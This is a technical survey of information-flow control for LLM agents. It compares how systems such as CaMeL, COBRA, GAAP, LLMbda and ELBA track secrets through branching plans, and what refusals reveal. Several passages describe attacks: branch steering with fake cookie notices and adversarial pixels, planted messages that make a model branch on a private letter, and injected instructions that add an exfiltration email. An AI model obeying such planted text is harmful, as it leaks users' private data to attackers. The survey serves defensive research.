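| Office | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Messaging | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, so the agent's actions can't be listed in advance. Tasks in the first two columns can still leak secrets through the values they pass along, but those leaks are explicit flows.

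### CaMeL and planned branches

A planner can handle data-dependent tasks by writing a program with conditions and loops. CaMeL, which several recent systems build on, works this way. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes its two language models. The planning model writes a Python program from the user's request and descriptions of the environment. The quarantined model interprets tool results when the program calls it. An execution layer runs the program and tracks which values each new value depends on.

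Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, explain how CaMeL uses this record. Each value has "capabilities", which state where it came from and who may receive it. Before a tool call, a policy written for that tool checks the capabilities of the arguments. Such policies can express more than a simple comparison of labels, but the protection depends on someone writing each one correctly.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the main guarantee control-flow integrity. An agent has this property if its execution "is confined to a control-flow plan" that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. They define a control-flow plan as a program, written in advance, that determines which tools the agent calls and in what order "as a function of intermediate tool return values and computations". Data therefore can't add a branch to the plan, but they note that it can select among the existing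 ones.

The clinic booking could look like this as a branching program:

```
letter := read_letter()
finding := quarantined_model("Which finding does this report?", letter)
if finding = "blood cancer" then add_to_calendar("Quayside Clinic", "Tuesday, 10:00")
if finding = "thyroid disease" then add_to_calendar("Ashgrove Clinic", "Tuesday, 10:00")
if finding = "diabetes" then add_to_calendar("Millbank Clinic", "Tuesday, 10:00")
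if finding = "liver disease" then add_to_calendar("Northgate Clinic", "Tuesday, 10:00")
```

Every run of this program satisfies control-flow integrity, yet every run reveals the finding to colleagues. If the letter is reassuring, the missing entry reveals that. The program is worse than the plain list in one respect, because a check on the arguments alone lets the clinic names through. The list had to pass the clinic's name as a value that carried the letter's label. Here the planning model wrote all four names before the letter arrived, so their recorded origin is the user's request.

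Loops reveal numbers. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to acknowledge every complaint in a confidential inbox:

```
for each email in read_inbox():
    if quarantined_model("Is this a complaint?", email) = "yes"
        then send_reply(email, "Thank you, we will look into this.")
```

If an agent sends an identical reply to each complaint, a colleague who can see only how many messages the account has sent still learns how many complaints arrived. A loop can leak information without a condition inside it, because a program that makes one visible call for each item on a list reveals the list's length.

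A branching program still has advantages over an agent that decides as it goes. Planted text can't add a new visible action to the program, and a reviewer can read it before it runs and work out what it might reveal. The program also contains the branches that a run doesn't take, so a system can label them in the classical way.

### How many tasks fit into a fixed program?

Nearly all web tasks may fit a plan fixed in advance. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides web tasks into three classes. Its figures come from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026), which examined the 860 tasks in the WebArena benchmark without running an agent on them.

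| Class | What the task needs | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | An ordinary program | Put the highest-rated headphones under $200 in the cart | 81% |
| Safe with influence | A program that also asks a model to interpret text | Summarise product reviews | 19% |
| Replan-needed | Actions that only the data can specify | Do everything that the incoming emails ask for | 0% |

These shares hold only if every website offers a complete and trustworthy set of operations for programs to call, and most don't. Chow and colleagues built such interfaces by hand for four of WebArena's simulated sites and tested an agent called Baya, which writes a program before it has any access to the site. Averaged over three models, Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks. An agent that had the same interfaces but chose each step as it went completed 66.7%, and one that used only a browser completed 55.1%. A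 fixed program therefore needn't reduce performance when the planner knows in advance what each site can do.

"Safe" here means that planted text can't add operations, not that secrets stay private. In one task discussed by Piet and colleagues, the agent replies to a comment only if its author has responded, so whether the agent replies reveals whether the author did. For confidentiality, it doesn't matter whether a model or a simple comparison makes the decision. Only 13 of the 627 programs that Baya wrote contained a request to a language model, but the others could still branch on private data with ordinary code.

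Chow and colleagues' classes also differ from those of Costa and colleagues. Costa and colleagues class the meeting request as data-dependent because no single list of calls handles every inbox, but Chow and colleagues would class it as safe with influence because a single program can handle them all. Tasks that meet both definitions are the ones in which a fixed plan works and an implicit flow remains.

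Planners also add branches for practical reasons. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo had an average of 3.7 branches, although most of the tasks would fit into a plain list of steps. They also built CaMeL-NOVA, a version for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. A planner that can't see the screen has to prepare for cookie notices, missing buttons and programs that may already be open. CaMeL-NOVA's plans had an average of 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, and about half of the planned steps were alternatives that a given run didn't use.

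The extra preparation helped. Of 60 tasks that a small model, UI-TARS, had completed without a fixed plan, a simpler adaptation with 11.3 branches per plan completed 4 at the first attempt, and CaMeL-NOVA completed 25. CaMeL-NOVA's planner also received general advice on using websites and applications, so the improvement wasn't due to the branches alone. Even with five attempts, CaMeL-NOVA completed only 39 of the 60. A planner that can't read any data has to plan for more situations to complete more tasks, and every additional branch is another place where private data might affect a visible action.

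### Steering a plan into the wrong branch

An attacker who can't change a plan may still influence which branch runs. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering in work first published in January 2026. At each decision, CaMeL-NOVA's plan has a quarantined vision model describe the screen. A second query checks whether the description matches a condition the planner predicted, such as "a cookie notice is visible", and the answer selects the branch. An attacker may control part of the screen, such as an advertisement.

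The researchers demonstrated two attacks in which the agent took only steps that the planner had written. In one, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. Plans for web tasks routinely include steps to dismiss such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. In the other, the researchers adjusted the pixels of a banner on a medical website. The vision model then chose the link to a particular drug over the page that the user wanted, and gave a plausible reason for its choice.

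Two defences based on cross-checking did not solve the problem. Comparing the vision model's answer with the page's underlying structure exposed the fake notice in simple image advertisements, but failed for advertisements that can contain their own page code. A second vision model had trouble telling fake notices from real ones without disrupting harmless tasks. It also missed the altered banner, even at a setting that raised many false alarms. The attacks assume that the attacker knows the user's task and can roughly predict the plan, which is reasonable for routine steps such as closing cookie notices.

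*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often such attacks work on a benchmark of 101 tasks, ranging from bank transfers to changes in a patient's dose. Existing agents could run 74 of its attack set-ups. The attacks succeeded in 67 of these (90.5%) against an ordinary agent that decides each step after looking at the screen, and in 65 (87.8%) against CaMeL-NOVA, so fixing the plan made almost no difference. The researchers designed the benchmark around this weakness, so the figures don't apply to prompt injection in general.

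### Limits on what each branch may do

Zingrillo and colleagues also built a defence called COBRA. Its planner writes a branching program from the user's request, as CaMeL-NOVA's does. Before the program runs, a further model call limits which sites each branch may contact, which tools it may call and, where the site's operations are known, which values it may submit. Software between the agent and the network then checks every web request and tool call against the current branch's limits. An agent steered into the payment branch, for example, still can't pay an account the user never authorised.

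COBRA stopped the attack in all 199 of the benchmark's test cases. When the same tasks were run without an attack, it kept 97% of CaMeL-NOVA's performance. When the researchers switched off the protection that each group of cases was meant to test, 174 of the 199 attacks succeeded, so the result wasn't due to weak attacks. The limits can be wrong because a model writes them. The model's limits gave the right decisions in 28 of 30 cases that the researchers annotated by hand. They were too strict in one of the remaining cases and too loose in the other.

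Blind planning still lowers the share of tasks a model completes. On a separate set of 361 computer tasks, Sonnet-5 completed 51.0% when it chose each step as it went and 38.8% when it filled both of COBRA's roles. It had up to five attempts per task in each case.

COBRA does much less for secrecy, because its limits restrict what each branch may do but not who may learn which branch ran. It also does not check that a branch's condition is true or limit how many permitted operations the agent performs. These gaps are tolerable when the danger is an unauthorised action, since even the wrong branch has to stay within its limits. In the clinic program, however, information leaks even when the agent takes the correct branch. The limits for the blood-cancer branch would permit the entry "Quayside Clinic", because the user asked for exactly that, and the limits for the other branches would permit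 the other three clinics. COBRA would also permit any number of identical replies to complaints.

### When the misled model has read a secret

Branch steering threatens confidentiality when the quarantined model reads a secret alongside an attacker's text. Suppose the worker asks the assistant to check the morning's messages and mark the lunch hour in the work calendar as "busy" if anyone has proposed a lunch meeting, and as "free" otherwise. The program shows the quarantined model all the messages at once and branches on its answer. The messages include the hospital's letter and one from an attacker who can see the calendar.

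Normally the calendar entry reveals only whether someone proposed lunch. But the attacker's message may cause the quarantined model to base its answer on the letter instead, so that the calendar shows "busy" if the letter reports a bad result and "free" if it reports a good one.

This attack violates none of the guarantees discussed so far. The planner wrote both entries before any message arrived, so control-flow integrity holds. The user authorised both entries, so COBRA's limits hold. Nothing copies the letter, so explicit secrecy holds. The plan fixes the question and the possible actions, but a model with hostile text in its input determines how the answer depends on the messages.

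An attacker who wants to cause harm needs a branch that is harmful when it runs at the wrong time, but one who wants to learn a secret needs only two branches that look different from outside, such as "busy" and "free". A loop can reveal more of the secret than two branches can. If the quarantined model returns a list and the program makes a visible call for each item, a misled model can return a list whose length depends on the secret.

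The example is inferred from the designs. Foerster and colleagues and Zingrillo and colleagues both tested for wrong or harmful actions, not disclosures, so the success rate of such an attack is unknown. For it to work, the attacker has to predict the plan well enough to know what each visible outcome will mean, and the quarantined model has to follow the planted text.

The planted text must also reach the model in the same query as the secret, or through an answer derived from it, and the planner has some control over this. If the program asks about each message separately, the attacker's message can change only the answer about itself, and that answer doesn't depend on the letter. The attacker could still force the entry to read "busy", but would learn nothing about the blood test. Separate queries won't help when the secret and the planted text are in the same document, or when the task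 requires comparing messages. They also don't remove the honest leak, since colleagues can still tell whether someone proposed lunch.

### Plans that change after the agent reads data

Suppose the planner's first plan is only to read the letter. After seeing the result, the planner writes a second plan, which books Quayside. Each plan is a plain list, but the proof no longer works because the second list depends on the letter. From then on, the agent is in the same position as one that had no fixed plan.

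A planner's choice of tools can depend on a secret even if the planner doesn't see the whole text. FIDES plans one call at a time. As long as it hides every secret result from the planner, its calls depend on secrets no more than a fixed list of calls would. But the planner can also restrict a quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a short menu such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding a message. It then reads the answer and uses it to pick the next tool.

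Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could accept one-bit answers even for important actions, because one bit is unlikely to carry an injected instruction. This is a sensible argument about integrity, but for confidentiality, one bit may be the entire secret, such as whether the worker needs a follow-up.

The planner can also receive more than one answer. Foerster and colleagues tried a version of FIDES on computer tasks and found that the planner couldn't react to the screen without seeing yes-or-no answers. They warn that unlimited answers could eventually reveal everything in a hidden value, so they capped each task at 70 function calls and each hidden value at five uses.

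Many systems revise a plan when a step fails. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend this because an agent with a rigid plan can't recover from mistakes in it. They also describe systems in which a small, reactive agent carries out each step. If a step is only "update the calendar", a model that has read the letter may decide what to write, so the plan doesn't fix the visible action.

Baya rewrites its program up to three times after errors. Its planner receives the old program and an error message, which can name an invalid or missing parameter but is not allowed to repeat anything from the website. This keeps planted text away from the planner, but whether an error occurs may still depend on a secret.

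Delegation can let data influence the choice of actions even when no agent visibly revises its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A database agent fetched the records. The coordinating agent's program inserted the summary into a sentence and sent that sentence to a notification agent, which treated it as its user's request. The notification agent's planning model received text that the other two planning models had not. When an attacker had planted an instruction in the database, the notification agent's plan included an extra email that sent the applicants' details to the attacker.

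That attack produced an explicit flow, but an implicit flow can take the same route without an attacker. The last planner has read the applicants' details before it chooses its tools, so its choice may depend on them. To fix this, Peters-Gill and colleagues send instructions and data through separate channels and show the receiving planner only the instructions. In a larger set of tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% with the separate channels.

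### Planning across several requests

The same difficulty arises across requests when an assistant remembers earlier results. If the worker asks for a summary of the letter on Monday and an appointment on Tuesday, Tuesday's planner needs a record that the summary exists. If the planner reads the summary itself, Tuesday's plan depends on the secret from the start.

Girrens and Wang designed SPA for this situation. It calls the planner only once per request. If the plan is malformed, breaks a rule or fails while running, SPA abandons the request rather than revising the plan. After a successful run, it stores each result with its label. Later planners receive a description of the result, including its format, its purpose and the request that produced it, but not its value. A plan can fetch the value by reference, and the stored label comes back with it. SPA's plans may contain conditions and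 loops, which SPA also labels.

In tests with several linked requests and the label checks on, the descriptions were informative enough for plans to reuse an available earlier result in 89.9% of the cases that called for one. On AgentDojo, SPA completed 53.0% of tasks without the checks and 29.0% with them. In the tests with linked requests, it completed 62.5% without them and 35.3% with them. Girrens and Wang attribute the drop mainly to the rules about untrusted data, so the figures don't show how much the secrecy rules alone would reduce completion.

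Even a plan fixed before any data is read can depend slightly on secrets from earlier runs. SPA stores results only if a run succeeds, so if a private value makes Monday's run fail, Tuesday's planner receives a shorter list of stored results and may produce a different plan.

The user can also carry a secret into the next plan. After reading the letter, the worker may ask for an appointment at Quayside. COBRA can cause this itself, because it asks the user for important values it can't get from a trusted source and then writes a new plan from the answer. The planner still finishes the plan before any tool runs, and the plan may be a plain list, but the secret is now in the text that the planner reads. SPA gives each request a label and applies it to everything the planner writes, so it can block the calendar entry if someone has marked the request as private. FIDES treats requests as public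 by default, so it would allow the entry.

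## How can a system track the branches inside a plan?

A plan written as a program contains every branch in its text, so a system can label each one. Four recent designs do this in different ways. The example used to compare them is an agent that manages a customer's bank account. The balance is secret, and an outsider can read one mailbox that the agent sometimes writes to.

```
balance := read_balance()
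if balance > 10,000 then send_email(outsider, "Hello")
```

The message is a constant, but its presence or absence reveals whether the balance is above 10,000.

### The variable that CaMeL leaves public

CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a Python program, blocks this email. Garby and colleagues examined CaMeL's interpreter using a plan of this kind. They explain that because the condition reads the balance, the interpreter runs the branch with a secret program-counter label and refuses the call. The same label would stop the four clinic entries in the branching booking program, which pass a check on the arguments alone.

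A branch can also change a variable and leave the visible call for later:

```
balance := read_balance()
low := true
rich := true
if balance > 10,000 then low := false
if low then rich := false
if rich then send_email(outsider, "Hello")
```

This is Fenton's counterexample with an email at the end. With a high balance, CaMeL skips the assignment to *rich*. Because CaMeL raises a variable's label only in the branch it takes, *rich* stays true and public, and the email goes out. With a low balance, *rich* becomes false and no email goes out.

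An honest planner could run into the same gap, because programmers often set a flag in one place and test it in another:

```
overdrawn := false
if balance < 0 then overdrawn := true
if not overdrawn then send_email(outsider, "Hello")
```

If the customer is in credit, *overdrawn* keeps its public label, and by the same rule CaMeL would send the email.

Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL treats an untrusted value as trusted once the program has inserted it into text. They blame such surprises partly on the lack of a formal definition of CaMeL's labelling rules, which exist only as Python code that is hard to audit.

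### Labelling both branches in GAAP

Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, describe a system called GAAP that also labels instructions it skips. To make this manageable, they designed a very small planning language. A plan is a numbered list with two kinds of instruction:

- A tool call gives the tool's name, its arguments, the type of its result and the number of the next instruction.
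- An "if" compares two values and gives two possible next instructions.

REF:3 stands for the output of instruction 3, and a jump to an earlier instruction creates a loop. Anything more complicated happens inside a tool.

In one of their examples, the user asks the agent to email a file to Alice and, if the email goes through, to complete the task described in the file. Slightly shortened, the plan is:

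```
1  read_file("information.txt")                     next 2
2  access_data("alice_email_address")               next 3
3  send_email(REF:2, "File", REF:1)                 next 4
4  quarantined_model("Is REF:3 true?")              next 5
5  if REF:4 = "yes"                                 then 6, else 7
6  new_plan("Email sent. Complete REF:1.")          end
7  print("I couldn't send the email.")              end
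```

GAAP's labels are the names of private items. The output of instruction 1 carries the file's path, and that of instruction 2 carries the name "alice_email_address". Before instruction 3 runs, GAAP checks whether the user has allowed these items to go to the recipient. If no decision is on record, it asks the user. In an annotation that Stanley and colleagues publish for a similar email tool, the tool's result keeps the label of the message body. The answer in instruction 4 therefore also carries the file's label, as does the condition in instruction 5.

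When a run reaches an "if", GAAP finds the nearest later point that every route must pass through, which compiler writers call the nearest post-dominator. GAAP then adds the condition's labels to the inputs and outputs of every instruction on any route to that point, including instructions that this run will skip. In Alice's plan, the two routes meet only at the end, so instructions 6 and 7 both carry the file's label.

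GAAP's language has no variables to reassign, but a plan can test the output of an instruction that may not have run. That gives a version of the leak that CaMeL misses. Suppose that *note* is a tool that returns its argument, and that a missing output never equals "no":

```
1  read_balance()                      next 2
2  if REF:1 > 10,000                   then 4, else 3
3  note("no")                          next 4
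4  if REF:3 = "no"                     then 6, else 5
5  send_email(outsider, "Hello")       next 6
6  print("Finished")                   end
```

With a high balance, the run skips instruction 3 and sends the email. A tracker that labels only the instructions it executes would leave REF:3, the output of instruction 3, unlabelled. GAAP labels REF:3 as soon as it reaches instruction 2, because instruction 3 is on one of the routes from instruction 2 to instruction 4, where they meet. The second condition is therefore secret, so instruction 5 takes on the balance's label and GAAP checks whether the outsider may receive the balance. The routes from instruction 4 meet at instruction 6, so GAAP leaves instruction 6 unlabelled, which avoids label creep.

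GAAP labels every instruction inside a loop. If an agent uses a secret inbox to decide how many identical replies to send, each reply carries the inbox's label, so GAAP also protects the number of replies.

The planner can request an intermediate result and then write a new plan, as in instruction 6 for Alice. GAAP first checks that the user allows the model's provider to receive the data. It then puts the data's labels on every call in the new plan, much as a context label would.

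SPA, from Girrens and Wang, also labels conditions and loops, but it checks the complete plan before the first tool runs, so it would reject the balance plan whatever the balance was. GAAP checks at each call, which gives the user a chance to permit the disclosure.

### Attacks, completed tasks and costs

Stanley and colleagues tested GAAP with GPT-5.6 Sol on 20 tasks and seven attacks. One attack uses an implicit flow. Text planted in a file makes the agent call one tool if a private record shows that the user has diabetes and another if it does not, so an observer can learn from the choice of tool whether the record shows diabetes. The researchers expected this attack to be relevant to 11 of the 20 tasks.

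GAAP stopped all seven attacks on every task. Without protection, each attack succeeded on at least one task. Five attacks succeeded when a second model had to approve the agent's calls, and five succeeded against Conseca, which uses an isolated model to write a policy for each task. Both defenses had trouble with the diabetes attack, because each call looked like a normal part of the work.

The result depends partly on how people answer GAAP's questions. The researchers prepared most of the permissions in advance and answered the remaining requests by hand. A hurried user might approve a disclosure that the researchers refused. But GAAP's question names the private item and the recipient, so the user does not have to work out what a harmless-looking call would reveal. The question is also imprecise, because it covers the whole balance even if the email would reveal only whether the balance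 is above or below 10,000.

GAAP completed two fewer of the researchers' own 20 tasks than the unprotected agent. The researchers checked permissions on these tasks, and none failed because labels had spread too far. GAAP did about as well as the unprotected agent on the 97 tasks of AgentDojo and 10% worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 less predictable tasks. On those two benchmarks the researchers assumed that the user approved every disclosure, so the results show how planning affects performance but not how refusals would.

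Many of the failures came from instructions that the planner wrote too early. In one task, the planner instructed the quarantined model to find the most recent email about resetting a password. The model picked one from an unsafe address, and the rest of the plan used it without checking it. In another, the planner ruled out a second purchase attempt, but the shop then asked for a one-time code and a new attempt.

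Planning branches that never run also adds expense and time. Running the two public benchmarks cost $80.78 with GAAP and $28.25 without it, and the average task took 188 seconds instead of 28. In a separate trial of 100 tasks, GAAP asked the user 1.5 questions per task, compared with 3.8 when it could not reuse earlier answers.

### Conditionals in LLMbda

The formal language that Garby and colleagues designed for agents is called LLMbda. It has no variables to reassign either. A conditional returns a value, and the value carries the condition's label whichever branch produced it:

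rich := (if balance > 10,000 then true else false)

Here *rich* is secret for every balance, so a skipped branch can't leave it public.

LLMbda also gives at least the program-counter label to anything the program computes inside a branch, including constants and public values stored earlier. If the email tool checks the label of its text, it will refuse to send "Hello" because the label is secret. The rule would also fix the problem in FIDES, where a clinic's name kept its public label even though the hospital's letter had determined the choice.

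However, the conversation with the language model can change during a run. In an example from Garby and colleagues, a program asks the model to remember that *x* is false, tells it to set *x* to true if a secret is true, and then asks for *x*. LLMbda stops the run at the second message because the program is about to write to a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret.

LLMbda applies Austin and Flanagan's no-sensitive-upgrade rule to the conversation. Raising the conversation's label to secret only when the program sends the message would have the same flaw as CaMeL, because the label would stay public whenever the program skipped the message.

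### Comparing runs that may not finish

Garby and colleagues needed a definition of noninterference that handles both stopped runs and a model's random replies. Their first definition was wrong. It discarded unfinished runs and required each remaining outcome to have the same probability for every secret.

For example, suppose the agent picks "Hello" or "Good morning" at random, without using the balance. If it picks "Hello" and the balance is high, the program enters an endless loop. Otherwise, it returns the greeting.

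| Outcome | Low balance | High balance | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Good morning" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does not finish | 0 | 0.5 | not counted |

The balance affects only whether the run finishes, which a termination-insensitive definition should ignore. Yet among finished runs, "Hello" has a probability of 50% with a low balance and 0% with a high one. Discarding the unfinished runs creates this difference in greetings, so the rejected definition would count the program as a violation.

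The definition they adopted keeps the missing probability in view. Let *μ* and *ν* give the probability of each finished outcome under two secrets. Each may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability of not finishing. They are compatible if there is some *ω*, with a total of at most 1, such that

*μ*(*q*) ≤ *ω*(*q*) and *ν*(*q*) ≤ *ω*(*q*) for every outcome *q*

In other words, the two could become equal if more runs finished. In the example, *ω* gives each greeting a probability of 0.5. The stuck runs could all have returned "Hello", which would have removed the difference. Checking whether such an *ω* exists means adding up the larger probabilities and seeing whether the total exceeds 1, the same test applied earlier to the clinic bookings.

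The definition still allows a leak, because anyone who receives "Hello" can conclude that the balance is low. Garby and colleagues' bound limits the distance between the finished outcomes to the average probability of not finishing. In this example, the limit is (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25, and the distance is exactly 0.25.

Their theorem states that every LLMbda program has this property at every level of secrecy. If two starting points look the same to an observer, they lead to compatible distributions of what the observer sees. The theorem holds whatever the model replies, and it also covers programs that a model writes during a run.

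The proof constructs *ω* by running the program in an altered way. Once part of a computation becomes too secret for the observer, the altered run skips it and puts in an empty value. Garby and colleagues prove three facts about these runs:

- Each visible outcome is at least as likely as in the original program.
- The probabilities are the same for both secrets, because the altered run never uses the secret part.
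- The probabilities add up to at most 1.

These facts together make the altered distribution a suitable *ω*. In the greeting example, the altered program skips the secret test, never enters the loop, and returns each greeting half the time.

### What the Lean proofs cover

Garby and colleagues wrote the definitions, proofs and interpreter in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs, so the theorems apply to the program that runs the agent. CaMeL has no comparable theorem.

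A further theorem shows that running the interpreter on randomly drawn model replies produces outcomes with the same distribution as in the mathematical definition. It assumes that the model's replies follow a fixed probability distribution for each conversation. The proofs do not cover the network request that fetches a reply, and they treat its result as an arbitrary answer.

### Endorsement

Many useful tasks break a strict rule about trust. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill described in a file, the account number comes from untrusted data. LLMbda's explicit *endorse* command relabels such a value as trusted.

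With endorsement, noninterference no longer holds for integrity, because an attacker who controls the file can now affect the payment. Garby and colleagues prove that noninterference still holds for secrets, whatever the program endorses and whatever untrusted data the attacker supplies. Endorsing a secret value leaves it secret. An endorsed value is also never more trusted than the program-counter label, so endorsement has no effect in untrusted code, and an attacker's generated code can't use it to mark its own values as trusted.

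A program can restrict endorsement further by accepting only values from a short fixed list. With *n* possible values, the attacker can influence at most log₂ *n* bits. This works for an email's category but not for an account number.

The booking at Quayside needs the opposite exception, since the user wants an action to be visible even though it depends on a secret. Garby and colleagues note that their proof also works if the two kinds of label are swapped. A program could then declassify secrets and keep its guarantee about trust, but it would lose the noninterference guarantee for secrets.

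### LLMbda on banking tasks

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in LLMbda. Randori tries out its plan on invented bank data, writes a final version, and then runs that version on the real account. They tested it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, and reran CaMeL for comparison.

| Agent | Completed with GPT-5.2 | Completed with MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 |
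| Randori without endorsement | not tested | 26 of 48 |
| CaMeL without its policies | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 |
| CaMeL with its policies | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

With a third model, Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 36 runs with endorsement and 30 without. The margins of error are around 20 percentage points, so it is hard to tell whether Randori or the unprotected CaMeL did better. Randori's advantage over CaMeL with policies is clearer, but it comes partly from using only some of CaMeL's policies, in a less strict form, and from letting the planner endorse data.

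Two attacks succeeded in 1,296 attacked runs. Both were in a task where the user asked the agent to pay according to a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. A label can't show that a file the user chose to rely on contains the wrong bill.

Garby and colleagues also separated out the attacks that the plan's structure would stop anyway. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the plan would never contain the calls the attack needed. The other 47 are a better test of the labels and policies, and Randori resisted the attack in 421 of their 423 runs. These attacks mostly tried to change what the agent did with the account. The benchmark barely tests how well LLMbda hides a balance from someone counting emails, so the theorem is much stronger evidence of secrecy than the test results are.

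### A label that rises as the program reads

ELBA, the system from Zhou and colleagues, takes its label tracking from an existing Haskell library called LIO. Stefan, Russo and colleagues (2012), in *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions*, give the rule for its current label, which rises as a computation reads. If the current label is *L* and the new data has the label *D*, the label becomes *L* ⊔ *D*, where ⊔ combines the two. The computation may then write to a destination labelled *E* only if

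*L* ⊔ *D* ⊑ *E*

that is, only if the combined label is no more restrictive than the destination's.

LIO can block the leak in the balance plan without examining the conditionals. The program must read the balance before it can test it, and reading it makes the current label secret. Any later email to the outsider fails, in every branch and for every balance. The label stays secret after the branch ends, so the version with two variables fails too. Variables that the program can reassign have fixed labels in LIO, and the program can't write to a public one after the read.

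This approach applies the context label to code. *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (2015) calls it coarse-grained because one label protects every value in scope that has no explicit label. LIO therefore also blocks a newsletter that the agent would have sent to everybody regardless of the balance. GAAP would allow the newsletter if it came after the branches had rejoined.

LIO has two ways to reduce this over-tainting. A program can pass the balance on as a sealed value without opening it. It can also call a function named *toLabeled*, which ELBA uses for its sub-agents, to read the balance in a separate computation that returns a sealed result. The program has to choose the result's label beforehand, and the separate computation can't read anything more secret than that label allows. An agent could use *toLabeled* to file a note about the balance in the customer's private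 folder and then send the newsletter, but it still couldn't use the balance to decide whether to send the newsletter.

LIO also lets a program set a ceiling on the current label, called a clearance. A read that would raise the label above the clearance fails. Stefan and colleagues give the example of a program that loops forever if a confidential paper review begins in a certain way. The check on writing doesn't catch this leak because the program writes nothing, but a clearance prevents it by stopping the program from reading the review.

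ELBA's tests include a case close to an implicit flow. AgentDojo's scoring counted 29 of 2,940 runs as successful attacks because the agent had opened a fixed web address. Zhou and colleagues reviewed these runs and found no violation. They say their policies would block the same request if the agent had already read sensitive data, because the request could reveal something about what the agent had read. An explicit-flow tracker would not block such a request, because the fixed address contains no sensitive data.

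On AgentDojo's 21 messaging tasks without attacks, ELBA completed 8 to 10 with its policies on and 14 to 18 with them off, depending on the model. CaMeL completed 4 to 6 with its policies on and 13 to 17 with them off. The two systems enforce different policies, so the gap doesn't measure their tracking methods alone. ELBA also lets its agents write new code after reading data, which helps them finish tasks but made ELBA about three times slower than CaMeL.

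Zhou and colleagues prove that ELBA keeps the guarantees of the language it is built on. If Haskell's type system ensures some property of every program it accepts, the property also holds for programs that call agents, as long as the type checker accepts each piece of generated code before it runs. The proof replaces every call to an agent with an ordinary function that asks the model for code, checks it and runs it.

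### What the guarantees assume

All four designs rely on an accurate description of the tools. GAAP needs annotations that identify who receives each argument and which private items a result may contain. Stanley and colleagues hope that an open community will write and audit them. Without an annotation, GAAP assumes that everything a tool receives may come back, which is safe but leads to more questions. LLMbda's theorem treats the tools as part of the program, and the developer still has to put a label check in each tool that reveals data. In ELBA, the current label affects only tools that go through LIO. CaMeL depends on a correct policy for every tool.

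The labels on incoming data matter just as much, and the effect of forgetting one depends on the system. LLMbda treats an unlabelled value as public and trusted, so a forgotten label removes the protection without warning. In LIO, the current label protects any value that lacks its own. GAAP labels private items by their names in a database that the user fills, and it labels tool results automatically. But it treats the user's prompt as public, so it doesn't protect the balance if a customer types it into the request.

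GAAP assumes the strongest observer, an attacker who may control the model and some of the services and may read every prompt. It doesn't hide the timing or order of the user's prompts. Stanley and colleagues argue for GAAP's guarantee from its design but don't prove it formally.

The observer in LLMbda's theorem sees the final result and the final conversation, as far as their labels permit. This observer is weaker than the outsider with the mailbox. If a real agent sent an email and then got stuck, the theorem would not account for the email because the run never finished. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that their model of tools is limited and that a better one would include interaction with outside services.

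Zhou and colleagues' theorem covers the sequence of visible tool calls, but it treats the language model as a fixed function from prompts to programs, so it gives no probabilistic guarantee for a model whose output varies between runs. LIO, like LLMbda, also allows information to leak through whether a program finishes.

None of these labels records when an instruction runs. In GAAP's balance plan, the last instruction is public because it runs for every balance. If the outsider could see it run, they might notice that it runs slightly later when the agent sends an email first.

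## What do refusals, errors and retries reveal?

A security check can leak the secret it protects. If it blocks a call only when the secret has a certain value, anyone who notices the block learns something about that value. The bank plan shows how, once it has a public step at the end:

```
balance := read_balance()
if balance > 10,000 then send_email(outsider, "Hello")
send_newsletter(everyone)
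```

The outsider is on the newsletter's mailing list. Suppose a check refuses the email and stops the run before the newsletter goes out. The outsider then receives nothing when the balance is high, but gets the newsletter when it is low, because the program never tries to send the email. The outsider never sees "Hello" but can still tell whether the balance is above 10,000.

A refusal that happened for every balance, like SPA's rejection of the whole plan before it runs, would reveal nothing.

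### How much can one run reveal by stopping?

An observer can learn from whether or where a program stops, which researchers call the termination channel. An endless loop, a crash and a failed check can all reveal information this way. Termination-insensitive guarantees ignore this channel, and researchers often defended them by saying that a run leaks at most one bit, since it either finishes or doesn't.

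*Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, 2008) showed that this defence fails for programs that produce output as they run. Its example program counts up from zero, publishes each number, and gets stuck when it reaches the secret, so the last number published is the secret. Three checking tools of the time, Jif, FlowCaml and the SPARK Examiner, accepted programs of this kind. They allowed the output because the counting doesn't depend on the secret, and they allowed the test of the secret because it writes nothing.

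The same paper works out how bad such a leak can get. Let *k*(*o*) be the set of secrets that could have produced the outputs *o* seen so far. The smaller this set, the more the observer knows. The paper's definition requires that, for every possible next output *v*,

*k*(*o* then *v*) = ⋃ *k*(*o* then *v*′), taking the union over all possible next outputs *v*′

This condition means that an observer learns no more from seeing which output came next than from seeing that there was one. A deterministic program that meets it has only one possible next output at each point, so every run follows the same sequence and the secret determines only where the run stops.

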